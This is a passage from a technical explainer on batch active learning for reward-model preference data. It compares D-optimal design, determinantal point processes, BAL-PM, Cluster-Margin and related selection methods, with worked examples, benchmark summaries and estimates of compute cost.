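BAL-PM compares only prompts, so it can fill a batch with comparisons that all test caution on different topics. The BALD scores also stay fixed within a batch, so the method does not account for how the answer to one comparison can make another less informative. A pool with one pair per prompt would leave less room for improvement than the Reddit data, where repeated prompts were an obvious problem.

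The diversity weight needs tuning, although values ten times higher or lower still worked well. Melo and colleagues tuned it on held-out labels and used the 33,083 comparisons in Reddit's validation split to decide when to stop training. The reported savings exclude these validation labels, which outnumber the 24,000 labels the method selected. A developer starting a new project would need to use a much smaller validation set or borrow settings from other data.

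The ln D(x) term makes the method more likely to select nonsense prompts. A prompt whose neighbours are ten times farther away than usual gains 0.023 at the chosen weight, more than twice the penalty for a first selected neighbour. The developer should therefore remove broken prompts before selection.

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the 33% saving by late 2026. Top-k selection by BALD remains in use. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for fine-tuning models that handle images and text, draws 1,000 examples at random in each round and labels the ten with the highest BALD scores. It draws a subset to avoid the computation of scoring the whole pool, but this also leaves fewer near copies to choose from.

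A replication of BAL-PM would be fairly easy, since the code and labelled data are public and each run took about a day on one A100 GPU. It should test choosing prompts at random without repeating any until all have been used, a simple control missing from the original experiments. If this control performed nearly as well as BAL-PM, a developer could get most of the saving without an ensemble or a diversity weight.

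## Choosing by D-optimal design

An ensemble of ten reward models can represent at most 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and BatchBALD uses up most of that in its first few choices. D-optimal design avoids this limit by using a continuous distribution over the last layer's weights. Statisticians developed the method for planning experiments, and Stanford's course presents optimal design and Fisher information as the central tools for choosing comparisons.

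### The Fisher information of a batch

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels would fix the weights. For a linear last layer, it follows from the gradient of the loss, (p − ℓ)d, where p is the predicted probability, ℓ the label and d the difference vector. Only p depends on the weights. It changes at the rate p(1 − p) as the reward gap w · d changes, and the gap changes with the weights at the rate d. Differentiating the gradient therefore gives

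p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The label has dropped out, so a developer can calculate this matrix before paying for the label. For independent labels the matrices add up, and the Fisher information of a batch is

F = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢ dᵢᵀ

This second derivative describes how sharply the loss curves around the best-fitting weights. If the loss curves sharply, slightly different weights fit the labels much worse, so few values remain plausible. With many labels, the covariance of the estimated weights is about F⁻¹. Suppose a model has one weight, and every comparison has d = 1 and p = 0.5. Then 100 labels give F = 25 and a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the estimated weight, and 400 labels reduce it to about 0.1. Nobody knows the true p in advance, so developers use the current model's prediction.

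### What the determinant rewards

With several weights, F is a matrix, so a developer must reduce it to a single number to compare batches. D-optimal design uses the determinant. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det F), so the batch with the largest determinant leaves the smallest ellipsoid. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among a set of predictions. Shen and colleagues prefer the determinant because it doesn't require inverting F or deciding which predictions matter.

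For two comparisons and two weights, the determinant is

det F = p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) × (area of the parallelogram spanned by d₁ and d₂)²

The first two factors are largest when the outcomes are open, and the area is largest when the vectors are long and point in different directions. If the batch already contains the difference vector (2, 0) with p = 0.5, the second comparison gives these results:

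| Second difference vector | p | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.56 |

Even a fairly predictable comparison in a new direction beats an open one that nearly repeats the first.

D-optimal selection takes into account the length of the difference vector as well as how close the predicted probability is to 0.5. If a model has a single weight of 1, a comparison with d = 0.1 is almost a tie but has a Fisher information of only 0.0025. The information peaks at 0.44 when d is about 2.4, where the model gives one response a 0.92 probability of being preferred. Two almost identical responses therefore make a poor comparison, although a rule based only on closeness to 0.5 would rank them highly.

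### One step of sequential greedy selection

A batch with fewer comparisons than the model has weights always has a determinant of zero, because it leaves some directions untested. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which selects training tasks for teams of language models, has this problem even with single tasks. The determinant for one task is zero whenever there is more than one parameter, so it can't be used to rank tasks. The remedy is to start from a matrix B that already has a positive determinant and rank candidates by how much each one increases the determinant.

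In Bayesian terms, B is the precision of the weights before the batch, meaning the inverse of their covariance. It can be a multiple of the identity matrix, representing a prior distribution, plus the Fisher information from earlier labels. Adding a comparison then raises the logarithm of the determinant by

gain = ln(1 + p(1 − p) dᵀ B⁻¹ d)

The product dᵀ B⁻¹ d is the variance of the predicted reward gap. Each label in the direction of d reduces this variance, so a comparison loses its value once the model has learned enough about it, even if it will always divide annotators evenly.

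Suppose B is the identity matrix, every p is 0.5, and the pool contains (2, 0), an exact copy of it, and (0, 1.5):

| Comparison | Gain before any choice | Gain after choosing (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.693 | |
| Its copy | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.446 | 0.446 |

The gain from choosing (2, 0) first is ln(1 + 0.25 × 4), or ln 2. This choice doubles the first diagonal entry of B, which lowers the copy's gain to ln 1.5. The comparison in the new direction still has a gain of ln 1.5625, so sequential greedy selection takes it next, while top-k selection would take the copy.

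The copy can still be chosen later. Its gain of 0.405 is higher than the 0.307 that a copy of (0, 1.5) would now add, so it would be chosen third if the pool contained both copies.

The strength of the prior determines how soon repeats appear. With B equal to λ times the identity matrix, the second choice in the example changes with λ:

| λ | Gain from the copy | Gain from (0, 1.5) | Second choice |
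|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.647 | 1.891 | (0, 1.5) |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.446 | (0, 1.5) |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.055 | The copy |

A large λ means the developer assumes the weights are already well known. Each new label then barely changes B, so the gains hardly fall within the batch and the method behaves like top-k selection. In this example, that happens once λ reaches about 1.3. A developer who selects with a strong prior may therefore lose most of the diversity without noticing.

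### The link to mutual information

The entropy of a Gaussian distribution is half the logarithm of its covariance's determinant, plus a constant. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution with covariance B⁻¹ before the batch and (B + F)⁻¹ after it, the labels reduce its entropy by

½ [ln det(B + F) − ln det B]

This is the mutual information between the labels and the weights, which BatchBALD estimates from an ensemble. In the example, (2, 0) provides half of 0.693 nats, or 0.5 bits. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that the scores other selection methods compute from gradient lengths and gradient similarities also approximate information quantities of this kind.

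The Gaussian distribution is an approximation, and it is least reliable when the model has little data. A two-way label carries at most 1 bit, but for a comparison with p = 0.5, the formula gives more than that once the predicted gap has a standard deviation above about 3.5. The method may therefore overrate long difference vectors early in a project.

### The link to determinantal point processes

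Let X be a matrix with one row for each comparison in the batch, equal to √(p(1 − p)) times its difference vector. Then F = XᵀX, and a standard identity gives

det(I + XXᵀ) = det(I + XᵀX)

The matrix XXᵀ contains the comparisons' inner products, so it is the kernel of a linear DPP. D-optimal selection with an identity prior therefore finds the most probable batch under that kernel with the identity matrix added. For two copies of (1, 0), I + XXᵀ has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, while I + XᵀX has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Both have a determinant of 3.

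As in a DPP, the identity matrix keeps the determinant above zero and restores the 63% guarantee for sequential greedy selection.

*Bayesian experimental design using regularized determinantal point processes* (Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney, 2019) uses this connection to design experiments for linear regression. The method first solves an easier problem in which experiments can have fractional weights, then draws sets from a DPP based on det(XᵀX + A), where A is the prior precision. The resulting design is provably close to the best one if the batch is large enough compared with the effective dimension. When A is the identity matrix, the effective dimension is the sum of s/(s + 1) over the eigenvalues s of the whole pool's XᵀX, so eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 give 1.5 instead of 3. A batch much smaller than the embedding dimension can therefore be adequate if the prior already constrains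 most directions.

### Shen and colleagues' benchmark

Shen and colleagues compared these methods on language-model responses. They tested eight methods with three base models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Gold reward models supplied the labels, and the team repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The reward model was a small network on frozen embeddings, with 64 units in the last of its three hidden layers.

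Each round had these steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts, each with ten responses, which makes 22,500 possible comparisons.
2. Keep a random 20,000 of them as candidates.
3. Select between 125 and 1,000, obtain the labels and retrain the network.
4. Test the reward model on prompts with 500 responses each, by how well it ranks them and by the gold score of the response it ranks first.

One version of D-optimal selection considered only the new batch, while the other also included the Fisher information from earlier labels. With either version, reward models learned more from the same number of labels than with the other methods, and results varied less between runs.

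D-optimal selection beat both entropy sampling, which uses only the predicted probabilities, and a method that maximises the determinant of Σ d dᵀ without using those probabilities. It combines the probabilities with the determinant, so both seem to contribute to its performance. It also beat BatchBALD and the coreset method of Huggins and colleagues. Doubling the number of prompts or hidden units made little difference.

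Both versions of D-optimal selection did better with smaller batches, and their results were generally more stable. The other methods showed no clear trend with batch size. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so Shen and colleagues recommend small batches and frequent retraining. This schedule suits AI annotators better than a contract for 5,000 human comparisons a week, which is five times the largest batch tested.

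Every method needed fewer labels when the comparisons were between responses to different prompts, and entropy sampling improved the most. A gold reward model can score any response to any prompt, but a person may struggle to say whether a film recommendation is better than an answer about medicines.

The benchmark's main weakness is that its labels come from a gold reward model, which doesn't reproduce the disagreements between human annotators. It may also be easier for a small network to imitate another model than to predict people's choices. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) released the code and embeddings with *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of the work, so a developer could repeat the experiment with human labels.

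The method also treats the reward as linear in the last layer, an assumption that Lin and colleagues call restrictive. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method works because language-model embeddings are already close to linear features. They retrain the earlier layers each round, which corrects some of the error. However, the Fisher information still leaves out uncertainty about those layers.

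### Scoring every comparison once

Shen and colleagues don't use sequential greedy selection to look for the batch with the largest determinant. Their shortcut starts with all the candidates included, each with a weight of 1, and measures how quickly the determinant would fall if one comparison's weight were reduced. This ranks the comparisons by

score = p(1 − p) dᵀ F_all⁻¹ d

where F_all is the Fisher information of the whole candidate set. The method takes the k highest scorers. It is therefore a form of top-k selection, and a comparison's score depends on how many similar ones are in the candidate set, regardless of how many are already in the batch.

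Suppose m copies of a comparison point in a direction that no other candidate tests. Together they contribute m times p(1 − p) d dᵀ to F_all, so each one scores 1/m. If the lowest score that earns a place in the batch is 0.01, the method makes these choices:

| Copies among the candidates | Score of each | Copies in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

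The batch contains all 50 copies of one question and none of the 1,000 copies of another. Sequential greedy selection would usually take a few of each.

The length of the difference vector and the value of p cancel out of these scores, so a unique comparison scores 1 even if its outcome is nearly certain. A comparison that includes a response with broken formatting could easily be both unique and predictable. Adding a prior to F_all reduces the scores of short vectors and predictable outcomes, but two copies of an informative comparison can still both be chosen.

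Real difference vectors combine many directions, so a batch will seldom miss a direction completely. The scores across all candidates add up to the number of weights, which was 64 in the benchmark, for an average of 0.0032 per candidate. If a direction appeared only in identical candidates, there would have to be more than about 300 of them before each scored below the average. The benchmark results show that the shortcut can work well, but not how much sequential greedy selection would have added. The lack of rescoring may also partly explain why smaller batches did better, since retraining between batches lets the method correct itself.

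Shen and colleagues mention drawing comparisons at random with probabilities proportional to their scores as an alternative, which avoids much of the problem. The m copies have a combined score of 1 however many there are, so in a batch of 500 with 64 weights, a direction with 1,000 copies would receive about eight labels instead of none.

### Zhao and Jun's objection

Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimal design pursue the wrong goal. Both reduce uncertainty about the size of reward gaps, but picking the better response requires only the sign. Suppose the reward model's confidence interval for one gap runs from 1 to 5 and for another from −0.3 to 0.7. A rule that favors wide intervals would select the first comparison, although its interval is entirely positive and the better response is already clear. The second interval is narrower but includes zero, so which response is better remains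 uncertain.

They propose choosing the comparison with the most remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |predicted gap|

This is −1 for the first comparison and 0.3 for the second. The first term favours poorly known directions, as D-optimal selection does, and the second favours comparisons whose predicted outcome is close to even, as uncertainty sampling does.

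Zhao and Jun illustrate the difference with d comparisons that each test a separate weight. One gap is a small ε, and the rest are 1. A greedy G-optimal rule samples every direction almost equally until the hardest one is settled, which takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Their rule stops sampling the easy directions once they are settled and needs about d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 directions and an ε of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

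D-optimal selection has the same weakness here. If a direction already has t labels, one more adds about ln(1 + 1/t) to the objective. The factor p(1 − p) cancels because it appears in both the old information and the new, so the method also spreads its labels evenly across directions. How uncertain a comparison's outcome is therefore affects the early choices much more than the later ones.

The experiments fit this pattern. Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward model on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, with human labels, batches of 50 and 50 random splits. D-optimal selection did well at first but then improved more slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The new rule predicted held-out preferences better than all five alternatives. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to D-optimal selection ignoring the labels it collects. But their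 formula for it includes the current model's predicted probabilities, so the declining influence of those probabilities may be a better explanation.

They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. Their rule did better than every alternative at all three label budgets. The improvement over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

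A second algorithm, which has stronger theoretical guarantees, was tested only on artificial data. Of the 100 comparisons, 40 had small gaps and shared one direction, apart from a component along the true weights. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on these 40, left the other directions poorly estimated and did much worse than every other method. Preferring close calls can therefore produce redundant labels. Choosing by remaining uncertainty could do the same if a developer scored the pool only once per batch. Updating the interval widths after each choice, as D-optimal selection does, would avoid this.

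Whether the objection matters depends on what the reward model is for. Determining the sign of a very small reward gap takes many labels and may be of little use. If the gap is 0.05, annotators prefer the better response 51.25% of the time, and it would take about 6,400 labels to put that share two standard errors above half. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of reward gaps, which a rule designed only to determine signs may estimate poorly.

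### Weighting errors by their effect on the language model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, make the final language model the goal. They studied direct preference optimisation and proved that the expected loss in the trained model's performance is governed, up to constants, by

trace(G Σ⁻¹)

where Σ is the average of g gᵀ over the chosen comparisons, with g playing the role of the difference vector, and G measures how strongly each direction in the parameters affects the language model's behaviour. An error in a direction that hardly changes the responses then counts for little.

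Suppose errors in one weight matter nine times as much as errors in another, and each comparison tests one of the two. If we ignore differences in p, D-optimal design divides the labels equally between them. When a share s of the labels goes to the more important weight, the new criterion is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). It is smallest at s = 3/4, where it equals 16, compared with 20 for an equal split.

The ideal design depends on the parameters that training is supposed to find, so Han and colleagues use those of the starting model instead. They can then choose the whole batch before collecting any labels. In simulations, the resulting design did almost as well as the ideal one and better than uniform sampling.

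They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's training set. GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses, and it chose the model's response more often when the model was trained on the selected comparisons than when it was trained on an arbitrary subset. These budgets are at least half of the pool, and none of the language-model experiments included D-optimal selection, so these experiments don't show that the new criterion is better.

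### When the annotator is a biased AI judge

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in a different setting. It combines a few human labels with many from an AI judge whose preferences differ systematically from people's. It models the judge's reward gap as the human gap plus a bias that depends on other features of the preference comparison.

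Suppose a developer wants to learn how much people value caution, and the judge has an unknown preference for long responses. If the more cautious response is also the longer one in every comparison, the developer can't tell the two preferences apart from the judge's labels. If the cautious response is longer in half of the comparisons and shorter in the rest, the effects of length cancel out. D-optimal selection gives both batches the same score if it considers only caution.

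Du and colleagues correct for this with the effective information

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

where A is the information about human preferences, D the information about the judge's bias, and C measures the overlap between them. With difference features of size 1 and p = 0.5, two comparisons in which caution and length go together have A = C = D = 0.5, so the effective information is zero. If length points the other way in one of them, C is zero and the effective information is 0.5. Their method, called NAOD, also weights errors by their effect on the language model.

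They tested it on 49,635 human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 17 AI judges. The budgets ranged from 32 to 512 human labels and from 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret in the table measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned rewards falls short of that implied by a reference model fitted to separate human labels.

| Method | Regret, in thousandths | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
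|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random selection | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| NAOD without the bias correction | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal, including earlier labels | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| D-optimal, new batch only | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection without using any information about the judge's bias. The reward model didn't predict the winner any more often, so the improvement was in the size of the estimated rewards. NAOD without the bias correction still weights errors by their effect on the language model, but it had higher regret than D-optimal selection.

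NAOD's advantage over D-optimal selection was largest with 256 judge labels and shrank as the number of judge labels grew. With 1,024 judge labels, the confidence interval for the difference included zero at every human budget, and D-optimal selection was slightly better on average with 256 or 512 human labels.

The test provides little evidence about diversity in large embeddings, because Du and colleagues reduced each comparison to two features for the reward and two for the bias, and allowed at most one comparison from any group that shared a prompt or response. With only two directions to cover, a batch of 256 is very unlikely to miss one. The method also needed 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn these features, and the budgets don't include them. In simulations with too little earlier data, the method estimated the bias badly, so correcting for it made the results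 worse.

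## Running the selection on batches of thousands

The illustrative contract requires 5,000 comparisons a week from a pool of 100,000. Most selection methods can handle the computation easily. Shortlists, quotas and late labels cause more trouble because they can let near-duplicates back into the batch.

### Time and memory for each method

In most methods, computing inner products between difference vectors takes most of the running time. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, each inner product takes 4,096 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Comparing one chosen comparison with the whole pool takes 4.1 × 10⁸ multiply-adds, and repeating this for 5,000 choices takes 2.0 × 10¹². The pool's difference vectors fill 1.6 GB at single precision (four bytes per number).

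The table gives the time and memory needed to choose one batch from the whole pool, excluding the memory that holds the vectors. The figures are for ten ensemble members, 10,000 sampled outcomes for BatchBALD, 20 passes for k-medoids and a different prompt for every comparison. The times are based on 10¹¹ multiply-adds a second, a modest rate for a GPU.

| Method | Multiply-adds | Time | Extra memory |
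|---|---|---|---|
| k-medoids | 4.1 × 10¹³ | 7 minutes | Under 0.01 GB |
| Farthest-point coreset | 2.0 × 10¹² | 20 seconds | Under 0.01 GB |
| Sequential greedy DPP | 3.3 × 10¹² | 33 seconds | 2 GB |
| BatchBALD | 10¹⁴ | 17 minutes | Under 0.01 GB |
| D-optimal, sequential greedy | 3.9 × 10¹² | 39 seconds | 0.07 GB |
| Prompt-entropy counts | 2.0 × 10¹³ once, then 5 × 10⁸ per batch | 3 minutes once, then under a second | 0.01 GB |

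In D-optimal selection, computing the starting variance dᵀB⁻¹d of every candidate takes 1.7 × 10¹² of the total operations. After each choice, the method can update the variances with one inner product per candidate instead of inverting the matrix again. With a last layer of 64 inputs, as in the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, the total falls to about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, which takes under a second.

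The prompt-entropy method needs each prompt's distance to its 13th nearest neighbour. Melo and colleagues point out that these distances never change, so a developer can compute them once. The developer can also store, for each prompt, a list of the other prompts whose radius includes it. With these lists, which hold about 1.3 million entries in all, each choice changes only about 13 counts.

The BatchBALD figure is optimistic, since the method took hours to choose 500 items in the experiments on stochastic batches. Rubashevskii and colleagues consider it practical only for batches of tens. Their Large BatchBALD would need about 2 × 10¹¹ operations here, almost regardless of batch size. Ten ensemble members can supply at most 3.3 bits of information, so neither method can rank 5,000 comparisons well with them.

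Embedding the pool takes far more computation than any of this. Running 200,000 responses of 500 tokens each through a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ multiply-adds, roughly 200,000 times as many as the DPP. A developer who freezes the language model only has to embed the pool once.

### Fast greedy selection with a DPP

A simple program for greedy DPP selection would recalculate a determinant for every candidate after every choice. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, found a much faster way to get the same result. In the picture of comparisons as arrows, the algorithm tracks ρᵢ, the squared length of the part of arrow i that the batch doesn't yet cover:

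1. Set ρᵢ to L_ii, the candidate's squared score, and give each candidate an empty list cᵢ.
2. Choose the candidate j with the largest ρⱼ.
3. For every other candidate, calculate e = (L_ij − cᵢ · cⱼ) / √ρⱼ. Add e to the end of the list cᵢ and subtract e² from ρᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch is full.

In the earlier example, one comparison has a score of 1, its near copy has a similarity of 0.95 to it, and a different comparison has a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.1 to both. After the first choice, e is 0.95 for the near copy and 0.08 for the different comparison. Their remainders fall to 0.0975 and 0.634, matching the determinants calculated earlier. The different comparison has the larger remainder, so it comes next.

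The lists grow by one number per choice, so the updates take 5,000² × 100,000 / 2, or 1.25 × 10¹², multiply-adds. The finished lists contain 500 million numbers, which fill 2 GB. Storing the full kernel would take 40 GB, but the algorithm needs only one row at a time, which a developer can calculate from the difference vectors and then discard. Calculating the rows adds the 2.0 × 10¹² multiply-adds that the farthest-point method also needs.

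The algorithm ran about 100 times as fast as the older exact method in laptop tests with up to 6,000 items. *Lazy and Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process* combines it with lazy evaluation. Since ρᵢ can only fall, a program can postpone updating any candidate whose old value is too low for it to be selected next.

Developers who reuse recommendation software should check for two features that can let duplicates into a batch. Chen, Zhang and Zhou suggest converting the cosine between two items to (1 + cosine) / 2, which treats opposite vectors as completely different. In preference comparisons, opposite vectors represent the same question with the responses swapped, so this conversion would hide duplicates. The software may also compare each new item only with the most recent choices. This suits a list that people scroll through, but in a labelling batch it would let in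 copies of the early choices.

### Cluster-Margin

Citovsky, DeSalvo and colleagues, in *Batch Active Learning at Scale* (2021), designed Cluster-Margin for batches of 100,000 to a million. It clusters the pool only once:

1. Label a random starting set, train the model and embed the whole pool.
2. Put each item in its own cluster, then keep merging the two clusters with the smallest average distance until that distance exceeds a threshold.
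3. In each round, shortlist the items with the smallest margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels.
4. Sort the shortlisted items into their stored clusters. Draw one at random from each cluster, starting with the smallest, and go round again until the batch is full.

If a shortlist of ten has clusters of one, two and seven items, a batch of five takes one, two and two items from them respectively. Drawing five at random from the shortlist would take an average of 3.5 from the largest cluster.

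The margin for a preference comparison is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.5, which can result from either epistemic uncertainty or label noise. A developer can shortlist by BALD instead to separate the two, and leave the other steps unchanged.

The main test used Open Images, a collection of 9 million images with yes-or-no labels for whether an image contains a given object. Each method selected ten batches, and the shortlist was ten times the batch size. The table shows how many labels Cluster-Margin needed to match each method's final precision, as a share of the labels that method used.

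| Compared with | Batches of 100,000 | Batches of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 52% | 35% |
| Margin sampling | 71% | 37% |
| Farthest-point coreset | 53% | 40% |
| BADGE | 66% | 38% |

The advantage over margin sampling grew with batch size, as expected if redundancy were the problem. BADGE and, for the larger batches, the coreset method had to process the pool in separate parts to finish in time, which may have worsened their results.

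A smaller test, closer to the illustrative contract, started with 10,000 randomly chosen images and then added four batches of 5,000. Cluster-Margin was the most accurate method on two datasets and tied with margin sampling on the third. All these tests were on image classification, not preferences.

Citovsky and colleagues also proved that a related method needs fewer labels than margin sampling. In their worked case, the number of labels shrinks by a factor of about D / log k, where D is the number of embedding dimensions and k is the batch size. For a batch of 5,000, the natural logarithm of k is 8.5, so ignoring constants, the result guarantees a saving only for embeddings with eight dimensions or fewer. The support for Cluster-Margin therefore comes from the experiments.

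### Min-Margin

Min-Margin diversifies a batch by using many models instead of measuring distances between candidates. Jiang and Gupta train 25 models on resampled versions of the labelled data and score each candidate by the smallest margin that any of the models assigns to it. They then select the candidates with the lowest scores, so the batch clusters near 25 decision boundaries instead of one. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

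In single-batch tests, Min-Margin matched margin sampling for small batches and beat it for large ones. It suits preference data less well. In the earlier ensemble example, four members split between 0.9 and 0.1 on one comparison and all gave 0.5 on another. The margins are 0.8 and 0, so Min-Margin ranks the second comparison higher, even though its expected information gain under BALD is zero. Min-Margin also still selects the top k by score, so exact copies score the same and can all enter the batch.

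With small batches and frequent retraining, neither method may be worth the extra effort. *Is margin all you need?* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared many methods on 69 tabular datasets, with up to 20 rounds and batches of 10, 50 or 200. No method clearly beat margin sampling, and Cluster-Margin with its longer shortlist did worse.

### How a short shortlist undoes diversity

Bahri and colleagues also tried Cluster-Margin with a shortlist only 1.25 times the batch size, and it performed much like plain margin sampling. A selection method can't reject more comparisons than the shortlist has to spare. Suppose 60% of the shortlisted comparisons repeat a question that another one already asks. Even a perfect diversity method then has to include some of them:

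| Shortlist for a batch of 5,000 | Comparisons it can reject | Different questions available | Fewest repeats in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 6,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

A shortlist of 50,000 contains half the pool, so it hardly filters by uncertainty. For this contract, 20,000 is a reasonable starting point. It keeps the most uncertain fifth of the pool and reduces the DPP's computation by a factor of five.

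Rejecting even a few comparisons can help. Citovsky and colleagues used the 1.25 ratio in their tests with batches of 5,000 images, and their method still beat margin sampling on two datasets. The pools in these tests contained at most about 73,000 images, so a ratio of ten would have left little or no filtering by uncertainty.

### Duplicates, caps and neighbour search

Before any of these methods run, a program can easily remove exact duplicates by hashing each comparison's text. It should first put the two responses in alphabetical order, so that copies with the responses swapped also match. It should also drop any comparison whose two responses are identical. If the developer wants several labels for some comparisons, it is better to request them deliberately than to leave copies in the pool.

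A cap on comparisons per prompt is nearly as simple. Melikidze and colleagues in effect use a cap of one. The cap has to leave enough comparisons to fill the batch. If the pool contains 2,200 prompts with ten responses each, a cap of two allows 4,400 comparisons, so a batch of 5,000 needs a cap of three. The cap should apply before the shortlist is made. Otherwise a few prompts can fill the shortlist, and the cap then leaves too few comparisons to choose from.

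Approximate neighbour search saves time and memory for methods that only need to know which comparisons are close. It organises the vectors so that a program can find most of a comparison's nearest neighbours by checking a small part of the pool. Storing 50 neighbours for each of 100,000 comparisons takes about 40 MB, compared with 40 GB for all the pairwise distances. The search has to look near both d and −d to find swapped copies. It will miss a few neighbours, so a few near copies may still reach the annotators.

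### Splitting the pool

A developer with millions of candidates can split them into parts and choose a share of the batch from each. With ten parts, the inner products take a tenth as much computation and the DPP's list updates take a hundredth as much. Emam and colleagues used split versions of BADGE and the coreset method on ImageNet to reduce computation in the same way.

The drawback of splitting the pool is that the method can't compare candidates in different parts. If the pool is split randomly into ten parts, two near copies land in different parts 90% of the time, and the method may choose both. It helps to keep all of a prompt's comparisons in the same part or to split by cluster. A developer can also choose 1,000 comparisons from each of the ten parts, then run the method again on those 10,000 to select the final 5,000. A pool of 100,000 comparisons doesn't need to be split.

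### Quotas by language or specialism

Vendors book specialists in advance, so a batch may need fixed numbers of comparisons in German or mathematics. Such quotas can also keep a selection method from neglecting part of the pool. Emam and colleagues found that most active learning methods did worse than random selection on ImageNet when they trained only the last layer, partly because the methods took too many images from some classes and almost none from others. Their own method, which takes equal numbers of images near each class's boundary, consistently beat random selection.

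Quotas weaken the guarantee for sequential greedy selection from 63% to 50% of the best possible value, as Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978. We can see why by pairing each comparison in the best batch with one that the greedy method chose for the same quota. The quota still had room when the method made that choice, so the comparison from the best batch can't have offered a larger gain. By submodularity, it would offer no more at the end. Adding the whole best batch to the greedy batch would therefore at most double the greedy batch's value, so the best batch is worth at most twice the greedy one.

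Losses this large can occur. Suppose a batch needs one French and one German comparison, and labels have no noise. The French pool has one comparison about caution and one about bulleted lists, each worth 1 bit, but the German pool has only one comparison, about caution. If the method happens to choose the French comparison about caution first, the German one adds nothing and the total is 1 bit. The best batch pairs the French comparison about lists with the German one and provides 2 bits.

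Filling the German quota first avoids the problem. In general, it makes sense to start with the quotas that offer the least choice. The proof doesn't depend on the order, so the 50% guarantee still holds as long as each choice takes account of all the earlier ones. Each quota also needs its own shortlist, because a single list of the 20,000 most uncertain comparisons might contain only 300 in German when the contract requires 500.

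### Selecting while labels are pending

From the second week, the developer can count the 5,000 pending comparisons as already chosen:

| Method | How to include pending comparisons |
|---|---|
| Farthest-point coreset | Treat them as existing centres |
| Sequential greedy DPP | Run step 3 for each of them before making any new choice |
| D-optimal selection | Add p(1 − p) d dᵀ for each of them to B |
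| Prompt-entropy counts | Add each one to the counts of nearby prompts |
| Cluster-Margin | Count them as already drawn from their clusters |

The D-optimal version slightly extends the one in which Shen and colleagues include earlier data, and it works because Fisher information doesn't depend on the label. The matrix stays the same size however many comparisons are pending, but 5,000 pending comparisons double the length of the DPP's lists. On the full pool, the lists would fill 4 GB and take four times as many multiply-adds to update. Only the directions of the pending arrows matter, so the developer doesn't need up-to-date scores for them.

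Emam and colleagues' formula for the farthest-point method includes all earlier choices as well as the new batch. By week six there are 25,000 earlier choices, so the formula gives about 9 × 10¹² multiply-adds. If the embeddings are frozen, a developer can avoid most of this computation by storing each candidate's distance to its nearest centre from week to week.

Once comparisons are labeled, they are no longer pending and the ensemble trains on them. If the vendor or developer rejects some labels, those comparisons should return to the pool and be removed from the counts. Otherwise the method will avoid questions that nobody has answered reliably.

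### Smaller deliveries within a contract

A contract for 5,000 comparisons a week may not require the developer to choose them all on Monday. Suppose the developer sends 1,000 each day, the vendor returns checked labels three working days after the annotators finish, and the small networks retrain overnight. The labels for Monday's batch can then guide Friday's choices.

| | One delivery a week | One delivery a day |
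|---|---|---|
| Comparisons chosen before any new labels arrive | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Labels pending at each later selection | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| New labels available for the last selection | 20,000 | 26,000 |

To keep annotators from running out of work, the developer can send a full week's batch in the order that a sequential greedy method chose it, and each night replace the comparisons that nobody has started. The first 1,000 comparisons in the batch are the same ones that the method would have picked for a batch of 1,000. A k-medoids batch doesn't have this property, because changing the number of clusters changes the centres.

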